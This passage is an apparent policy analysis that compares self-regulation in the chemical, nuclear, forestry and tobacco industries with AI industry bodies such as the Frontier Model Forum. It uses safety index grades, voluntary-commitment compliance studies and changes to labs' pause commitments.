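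To compare large and small factories fairly, they then estimated the emissions E* expected from a facility of size s in each sector and year, using the curve E* = α + β₁s + β₂s². A facility's score was based on the gap between its actual emissions and E*. A positive score meant that it polluted more than expected for its size and sector.

The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so some probably joined because the industry's bad name hurt them most. But membership did not get steadily worse. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

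Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in yearly improvement. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch of Responsible Care. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care did more to improve companies outside it, because activists and officials shifted their attention to them.

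The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them appear to pollute more. The data covered only emissions, while several of the codes dealt with other things, such as emergency planning and transport.

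Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. A firm might join because it expects trouble cutting its pollution, and membership would then look harmful even if it helped. They therefore used conditions at the firm's other plants that made it more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from local regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure would not directly reduce pollution at the Louisiana plant.

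The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so joining set a plant back by about three and a half years. The main weakness is that the estimate assumes plants are independent of one another. It could be wrong if, for example, Dow's engineers solved a problem in New Jersey and took the solution to Louisiana.

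King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental programme can make a plant dirtier because membership works a little like insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can show that it was following accepted practice, which relieves some of the pressure on the company. Its managers can then spend less on pollution control without anyone outside noticing.

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care is about accidents and comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction from an implied baseline of about 4.3. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% of that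 baseline.

Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but by very different amounts. The estimated reduction in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, which is, oddly, more than the estimated reduction in accidents of all kinds. These discrepancies make the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

If Responsible Care did reduce accidents but not pollution, the members' own interests may explain why. An explosion kills employees, stops production and makes the news, so a plant manager has good reason to follow advice on preventing one. Steady emissions of toxic gas cost the company much less. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about jailbreaks and hackers are more like advice on explosions, because members want to avoid those problems anyway. They would have less reason to follow a rule that delayed a profitable model, just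 as chemical companies had less reason to cut pollution.

### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care wanted independent inspection. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, introduced independent inspection in 2005 by requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

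To measure the effect of certification, researchers compared how members changed after 2005 with how other chemical plants changed over the same period. If members' emissions fell from 100 to 80 and non-members' fell from 70 to 50, the estimated effect would be zero because both groups improved by 20, even though the members' record would look good on its own.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data from 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies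 could have missed a small benefit. Still, many people in the AI debate treat outside audits as the main remedy for a weak industry body, and neither study found a measurable improvement from them.

The most likely reason is that the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of the emissions study, that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. A heavily polluting plant with an orderly management system could therefore pass.

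Laws and regulations also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care originally required by 2002, up from only 13% in 1988. Much of what a certified member proved to its auditor was therefore work that its competitors also had to do. This leaves open whether certification would have achieved more in an industry that has fewer laws, as AI still does.

Research on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the council modelled its audits, is more encouraging. The two studies that Vidovic and her co-authors regard as the most systematic both found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. One was by Potoski and Prakash, whose theory of clubs also recommends audits. A third study, however, found that certification was unrelated to reductions in emissions. So auditing a company's procedures sometimes helps, but it is a poor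 substitute for measuring its emissions.

### Programmes that expelled members

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* described how four American programmes checked on their members around 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was unusually lenient with its members, even for a trade association.

| Programme | Members | Outside verification | Response to a company that fell behind |
|---|---|---|---|
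| Responsible Care (1989) | Chemical makers | Optional; about half had been through it by July 2000 | Private pressure from the board and staff |
| Responsible Distribution Process (1991) | Chemical distributors | Compulsory every three years | Suspension or loss of membership |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (1992) | Textile makers | None, though planned | Peer pressure |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (1994) | Forestry and paper companies | Optional | Expulsion |

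The distributors' association was by far the strictest. It suspended several companies that missed the deadline for a first self-assessment in 1992. It removed three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and nine more for refusing audits of their premises. A company that failed an audit had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second audit. But the association did not name the companies it removed, so an outsider could not tell whether a former member had refused an audit or simply left.

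The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Under Responsible Care, chemical makers had to check the companies that transported and sold their products, and each maker sent its own auditors with its own questions. A single shared audit was less trouble for distributors, and a distributor that refused it risked losing suppliers. Because the shared audit checked written procedures, 18 makers also paid for a further inspection of distributors that handled the most dangerous chemicals, in which inspectors reported how workers actually unloaded the trucks.

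Closer scrutiny of distributors looks like one of the more reliable effects of Responsible Care. In a 1995 study that Nash describes, researchers interviewed 16 mid-sized chemical companies. The programme had changed almost nothing at some, while senior managers at others had put significant money into it. But all 16 had begun to audit the companies that carried their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. She had no data on whether the distributors' strict rules led to fewer spills.

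Expulsion may also affect who joins. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four programmes, which covered more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members.

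Lenox offers this as a probable explanation, and four programmes are too few to prove it. Papermakers and chemical companies differ in many ways besides how their associations treat laggards. The study is also about who joined, and a body could attract only clean firms without making any of them cleaner. The study still suggests that a credible threat of expulsion deters companies that want the reputation that comes with membership without doing the work. The Frontier Model Forum's published membership rules contain no such threat.

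### The nuclear industry's institute

Supporters of self-regulation have a much better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of how the industry transformed its safety standards after the accident. The title refers to the fact that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the utilities.

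INPO sends inspectors into the plants. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, they inspected each of 66 sites every 24 months and spent five or six weeks on each inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. That is 33 inspections a year for 26 utilities. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can watch a shift at work and recognise bad habits that would never appear in a manual.

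INPO then grades each plant and puts pressure on the person in charge. It has shared the grades at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose own businesses depend on his doing better. A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when setting them.

Embarrassment alone did not always make plants improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that its operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

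The regulator's power made INPO's criticism harder to ignore. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" when they explain why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care failed. They add that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. INPO also had fewer members to watch than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition among those members.

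Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, nearly all the firms often adopt a programme at once. The NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's account is persuasive about how INPO changed managers' behaviour, but it can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's the way the chemical studies try to.

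Some evidence points the other way. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (POGO, 1996) argued that the NRC had become far too accommodating. It quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, a respected industry body can weaken the regulator it depends on. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in years of visits.

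The oil industry has shown how hard INPO is to copy. After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported. Oil had many more companies than nuclear power, and they used a wider range of technologies and worried about revealing trade secrets. The commission also thought that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its role in setting safety standards, according to Petroleum News. The industry still put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

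Studies of other companies support the idea that self-regulation works better when a regulator is watching. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined American factories covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the authorities that they would police themselves. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. The last result weakens the case for trying to reform a careless AI lab by admitting it to an industry body and encouraging it to do better. But factories chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that the data did not show.

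Mendoza, in *Industry Self-Regulation Under Government Intervention*, studied an industry in which firms could join ordinary trade associations or a self-regulatory organisation with more government involvement. Members of either broke the law less often than other firms. Voluntary steps, such as requesting audits and attending workshops, accounted for more of the difference for trade associations than for the self-regulatory organisation. This result is more favourable to ordinary associations than the findings of the chemical studies, but it is a correlation, and firms that sign up for workshops may already have been more law-abiding.

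### Rival labels in forestry

When two bodies compete, a company can choose the less demanding one, and forestry is a good test of whether this lowers standards. Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its environmental, social and economic members have equal voting power, and independent certifiers inspect the forests. A year later the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade association, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The association needed to improve the industry's reputation. In polls it studied, about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry, according to Nash.

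At first the industry's scheme was much easier than the other, because companies reported on their own compliance. Many large American timber companies chose it, as the theory of forum shopping predicts. But the scheme later became stricter by introducing outside audits, giving people from outside the industry a share in running it, and eventually separating from the trade association.

The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that competition with the FSC pushed the industry's standard up. Environmental groups publicly compared the two sets of rules and pointed out each place where the industry's were weaker. Large retailers such as Home Depot had promised, under pressure from campaigners, to favour certified wood. The comparisons could therefore affect sales, and the industry's scheme kept its customers partly by closing the gaps.

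This is evidence against the view that a second, weaker body always does harm. It fits the case where outsiders can tell the two bodies apart and give the weaker one less credit until it improves. However, Overdevest's evidence is mostly about rules and procedures, and stricter rules do not prove that companies managed their forests better. Progress was also slow. Nash found that outside verification was still optional in 2002, eight years after the launch.

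The FSC was also strict from the start, so critics could compare the industry's scheme with it. AI has no equivalent. A comparison of the Frontier Model Forum, the Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFA would be easy to publish and probably useful, but the best of the three could still be weak. An independent group could fill part of the gap by writing the standard it thinks frontier developers should meet, even if none signed up to it.

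### The tobacco industry's research council

Tobacco companies created the best-known example of a body designed to shield its industry from criticism. In January 1954, American cigarette makers announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health through a new committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. The council funded real scientists, some of whom did good work, but much of the research avoided the question of whether cigarettes caused cancer. For decades the companies cited the council as proof that they took the question seriously and that it was unsettled. The 1998 legal settlement between the companies and most American states required the council to close. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for half a century.

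No public evidence shows that AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum to hide what they know, and they have been far more willing than cigarette makers to admit that their products could be dangerous. The tobacco case is still a reason to judge an industry body by whether the research it funds could produce results that would cost its members money, and whether it would publish them, rather than by the quality of that research.

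### How much of this applies to AI

Andrew King later listed what effective programmes share in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum to negotiate new rules. The other cases suggest a few more features, including serious consequences for firms that lose membership, coverage of the worst firms, and members who suffer when one of them fails.

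AI companies already have a forum in the Frontier Model Forum, whose workshops and working papers do this job reasonably well. Since it says it does not lobby, it avoids at least part of the American Petroleum Institute's problem. But a forum is the easiest feature to provide, and Responsible Care also had one, with thousands of meetings a year.

The threat of outside punishment is harder to arrange. INPO could rely on an agency with the power to close a plant, while SAFA's founders plan to operate without government oversight. Such an agency could exist for AI, but the companies can't create it themselves. Campaigners and customers could supply some of the pressure, as they did in forestry, but they would need to know which labs were careless. Customers can't tell that from using a chatbot, just as they can't tell from a piece of wood whether the company that produced it was careless.

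The benefits of impartial auditing in other industries will carry over to AI only if auditors check the right thing. Under Google's plan for a self-regulator, the first audits would test whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Responsible Care certification was similar, and it had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. An AI auditor could instead spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help out of a finished model, then compare the results with what the developer had reported.

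Harm from AI is much harder to measure than pollution. A regulator can count pounds of arsenic, but nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, and the worst outcomes may never happen or may happen only once. INPO had the same difficulty because meltdowns are rare, so it graded plants on how well they were run. An AI body could track how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, how many incidents its members have and how quickly they fix known flaws. Labs would learn to look good on these imperfect measures, but the measures would still be better than a count of published policies.

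Expulsion from an AI industry body would do a company little harm at present, though large customers could change that by requiring membership. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also set safety conditions for the smaller developers that rent their computers, much as chemical makers set strict conditions for their distributors. This would put pressure on the small firms first. The chemical makers' own emissions fell no faster than those of companies outside Responsible Care, and the largest AI developers might likewise be stricter with their suppliers and customers than with themselves.

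Self-regulation also requires the worst firms to join. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, suggested that most firms may keep to a voluntary code only if someone imposes it on the minority that would otherwise take advantage. All the nuclear utilities joined INPO, but an AI developer that dislikes an industry body's rules can stay out, and one based abroad may be beyond the reach of any American agency that tries to make it join.

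Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms, which is mostly an advantage. Six companies can notice when one of them stops contributing, and inspections would need few inspectors. If each inspection took six weeks, as INPO's did, a single team could visit all six members of the Frontier Model Forum in 36 weeks. Inspecting 24 major releases a year would take 144 weeks of work, which would require about three teams. INPO's 24-month cycle would be far too slow for AI.

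The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on competition. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania, since neither could take the other's customers. An AI lab that teaches a rival how to test faster may help that rival launch first. It is also less clear that one lab's accident would hurt the others. People who distrusted chemical companies mostly did not distinguish between them, but users can easily switch chatbots after a scandal, so a lab may even benefit from a rival's minor accident. A catastrophe would probably hurt all the labs, and their shared interest in preventing one is what makes their position most like that of the utilities.

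With so few firms, it is also hard to tell whether a body works. If every leading lab joins at once, researchers will have no non-members to compare them with, as happened with INPO. Responsible Care's critics could make their case because the EPA began collecting data two years before the programme started. SAFA's founders could allow a similar test by publishing each lab's figures on incidents, testing time and failed safeguards before the first rule takes effect.

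## What membership has meant for AI labs

AI labs don't publish comparable figures on testing time or failed safeguards, so outsiders compare them using policies, model documentation, news reports and surveys. In the main comparisons, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) score better on average than other developers. There is much less evidence that joining made them behave better.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

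The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and what a company has told legislators about regulation. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C 2.

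| Company | FMF member | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | 2.01 | C | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | No | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− | 0.98 |
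| xAI | No | F | 0.65 | D | F | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F | D− | 1.02 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded |

The four FMF members that the institute graded average 2.07, and the five non-members average 0.64. The institute did not grade the FMF's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft.

The members' lead varies by domain. If the reviewers' grades are converted into numbers, members are ahead by about 1.9 points in risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models, but by only about 1.0 in current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and actual incidents. Meta got a D− in current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, which is outside the FMF's remit.

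Part of the gap probably reflects how willing companies are to talk to the institute, since a careful but secretive lab would do badly under its method. The institute relied mostly on public documents and could not verify what companies told it. It also sent them a survey, which all four members answered but only one non-member, Z.ai, did. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, part of a campaign the institute organised.

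The scores have also changed in ways that membership doesn't easily explain. Meta ranked sixth out of eight in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), behind xAI and Z.ai, although it had belonged to the FMF for about a year and a half. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey.

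Among the eight companies in both editions, the members' lead over non-members grew from 0.97 to 1.35, almost entirely because the non-members' scores fell. The members' average rose by 0.03 because Meta's score rose, while the other three members' scores fell slightly.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including all six members, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing their models and protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to 31 December 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled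 the rest.

The table gives the percentage of items that each member satisfied, overall and for five of the eight commitments.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming (attacking a model to find flaws) | Information sharing | Security of model weights | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
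| Google | 77 | 67 | 75 | 33 | 50 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 33 | 75 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| Amazon | 67 | 33 | 75 | 33 | 50 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 71 |
| Average of the ten non-members | 41 | 17 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 54 |

The six members took the top six places. Among the others, IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

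One of the 30 points was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies earned it largely through FMF membership. Without that item, the members' lead would shrink only from 34 percentage points to 32.

A bigger problem is that many of the ten non-members are in a different business. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software, and a commitment to guard a powerful model's weights means little to a company that doesn't train one. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for asking all sixteen companies to make the same commitments. They gave companies no credit for anything they did in private, although most of the commitments did not require disclosure.

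These scores are almost two years old. Since then, the FMF's members have signed their agreement to share warnings, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have published safety frameworks. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six companies signed a new White House accord in September 2026, including two outside the FMF, xAI and Nvidia.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the promised safety frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

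Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records frameworks from twelve of the twenty. All six FMF members published one, but only six of the fourteen other signatories did. IBM and Samsung published less complete documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none in June 2026.

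The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline did more than FMF membership to get companies to publish safety frameworks. When the FMF admitted Amazon and Meta on 20 May 2024, neither had published one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared the next day. Both companies published their frameworks in February 2025, about nine months after joining and just in time for the deadline, the French summit, and METR had listed both by March. Microsoft, which helped to found the FMF in 2023, also waited until that February, as did Cohere, G42 and xAI, which have never been members.

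Amazon and Meta did not necessarily break the FMF's entry requirements. Under the published requirements, a company must disclose "guidelines" on evaluating and reducing risks, which could be much less detailed than a safety framework. But membership did not guarantee that a company had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 half of the members had not.

Even members' frameworks are disappointing. The Future of Life Institute concluded that they have "weak teeth", because they often lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind doesn't make clear who could stop a release against its executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. The reviewers liked Anthropic's best, partly because it names an officer responsible for the policy and provides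 for outside reviews.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks in more detail. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that a company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

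The six FMF members scored 24% on average, compared with 14% for the six non-members. G42, an Emirati non-member, outscored four of the members, though Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

These grades are for documents, so a company that promises a lot and ignores its promises could score higher than one that promises little and tests carefully. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. By May 2025, two companies, Anthropic (an FMF member) and G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*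 (2025).

### Members' conduct and the entry requirements

The members seem to meet most of the FMF's entry requirements, mainly because these are easy to meet. For instance, a member must support third-party evaluations. All four members in the AI Safety Index use outside testers or pay people who report flaws. Yet the Index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI also disclosed that one model was widely used inside the company for a period before outside testing ended. The FMF asks members to assess safety throughout a model's lifecycle, but it doesn't require outsiders to finish testing before employees start using a model.

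Members have weakened safety promises they had already made. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

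The reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, compared with a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and praised its detail and its provision for outside audits. A framework can therefore improve in most respects and still lose the promise that would burden the company most.

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is reasonable, but if each lab will pause only when the others do, someone has to check that the others have paused. All four companies already belong to the FMF, which could at least have asked them to agree on what would trigger a pause and how they would verify it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause in June 2026, but according to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An agreement among FMF members would still leave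 out xAI and the Chinese labs, so it might not meet the companies' condition for pausing.

The Frontier Model Forum has not publicly censured or removed any member. Its list of publications and news up to July 2026 contains no announcement of either, and no item devoted to the weaker pause commitments. In the five months after Anthropic's change, it published briefs on the security of AI agents, tests in several languages, and biological tools, among other subjects. Other members may have complained to Anthropic in private, but none of the four companies had restored its promise by the time the reviewers finished.

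The FMF's rules gave it little reason to act, because a lab that would consider pausing if its rivals paused still has the kind of review process the rules require. If the rules had required members to maintain an unconditional promise to pause, four of the six would have had to restore theirs or leave. That would have been a severe test of the FMF, since three of those four founded it and all four fund it.

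### Why the gap does not show an effect

Members could score better than non-members even if the FMF had never done anything, because a body that admits only careful labs has careful members from the start. The FMF intended to be selective. In December 2023, Meserole wrote in *Year in Review* that it hoped to admit companies with "a similar commitment to AI safety". Labs that already publish their safety work also have less to fear from applying. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the dirtier firms.

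Money and geography matter too. All six members are American, and nearly all are very large companies that can pay people to write frameworks and answer surveys. Of the five non-members in the AI Safety Index, only xAI is American. In China, government rules and standards matter more than public pledges, so Chinese companies' lack of voluntary commitments may be weak evidence of how they test their models. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese law for this reason, but reviewers can't easily grade unpublished practices.

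The scores in the White House study also point towards differences between members and non-members that have little to do with the FMF. If membership were the main cause, the gap should be widest on the subjects the FMF works on. Members led by about 48 percentage points on information sharing, the FMF's speciality, but by 65 on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which individual companies set up themselves. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap by date of signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the earlier group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

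Inflection signed with the first group, never joined the FMF and scored only 37%. It is of limited use as a comparison, because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff for evidence.

To estimate the effect of FMF membership, researchers would need a before-and-after comparison, like the one others used to study Responsible Care's certification, between companies that joined and similar companies that did not. Suppose the members improve from 40 to 60 points while the non-members improve from 30 to 45. The members would then lead by 15 points, but the estimated effect of joining would be only 20 − 15 = 5, because they already led by 10 points before they joined.

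Only Amazon and Meta have joined since the FMF began, so such a study would be limited to them. Researchers could apply the White House scoring method to the two companies' documents from before and after May 2024. Comparing them with Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, which signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments but never joined, would help separate the effect of the FMF from that of the pledges. The "before" scores should come from well before Amazon and Meta applied, so that the comparison includes any improvements they made to qualify, which would be a benefit of the entry requirements.

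Even then, two companies are too few for a confident conclusion. The FMF also publishes its guidance, so it may improve the practices of companies that never join. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate how useful the FMF is. A study based on public documents would also miss what matters most, such as whether testers get enough time before a launch.

The closest thing available now is a comparison of frameworks that companies first published in early 2025, around the same deadline. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues used, FMF members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft average 19%. Non-members Cohere, G42, Nvidia and xAI average 16%, or 13% without G42. The gap is much smaller than in the White House study, and even this gap could be due to the members' larger policy teams. These results are consistent with a modest benefit from the FMF's work, but not with one as large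 as the overall grades suggest.

### Shared knowledge and policing

The FMF can fairly reply that it never set out to police anyone, and none of its three mandates mentions enforcement. It would therefore be unfair to blame it for Meta's whistleblower policy. If its purpose is to spread knowledge, it should be judged by whether its members know more and use what they learn.

The safety frameworks offer a rough test of what membership has meant. In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole credits the FMF with "a key role in pioneering" them. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023, more than a year before the FMF published its first brief on what a framework should contain. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing provision for each of their criteria. Two years after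 the FMF began collecting best practice, no member came close to that score.

OpenAI, for example, scored 90% for its standing committee of safety advisers, while Anthropic scored only 10%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer in charge of its policy, while OpenAI scored zero. Both companies helped found the FMF, and each could read the other's framework online. They may have had good reasons not to copy each other, and the FMF might reject some of the criteria. But they clearly did not lack knowledge, so sharing more of it would probably not have closed the gap.

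The defence also doesn't explain the FMF's silence about the weaker promises to pause, because a body can report a change without punishing it. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies revise their frameworks without properly recording and justifying the changes, so outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. The FMF could publish a log of its six members' changes, with the old wording beside the new and each company's reason. It could do this without inspectors and without asking anyone to vote against a competitor.

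## Whether a voluntary body prepares the way for law or replaces it

People who want AI legislation disagree about whether industry bodies make it more or less likely. Some fear that voters and legislators will stop asking for a law once companies appear to police themselves. Others hope that companies will work out good standards voluntarily and that legislators will then make them compulsory. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a good case for comparing these views, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned it after the White House had tried and failed to create a body with public supervision. By early December 2026, none of the three companies had announced its launch.

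### How the plan lost its supervisor

In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues thought that the AI industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. Officials did draft an executive order for such a regulator, a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. But progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

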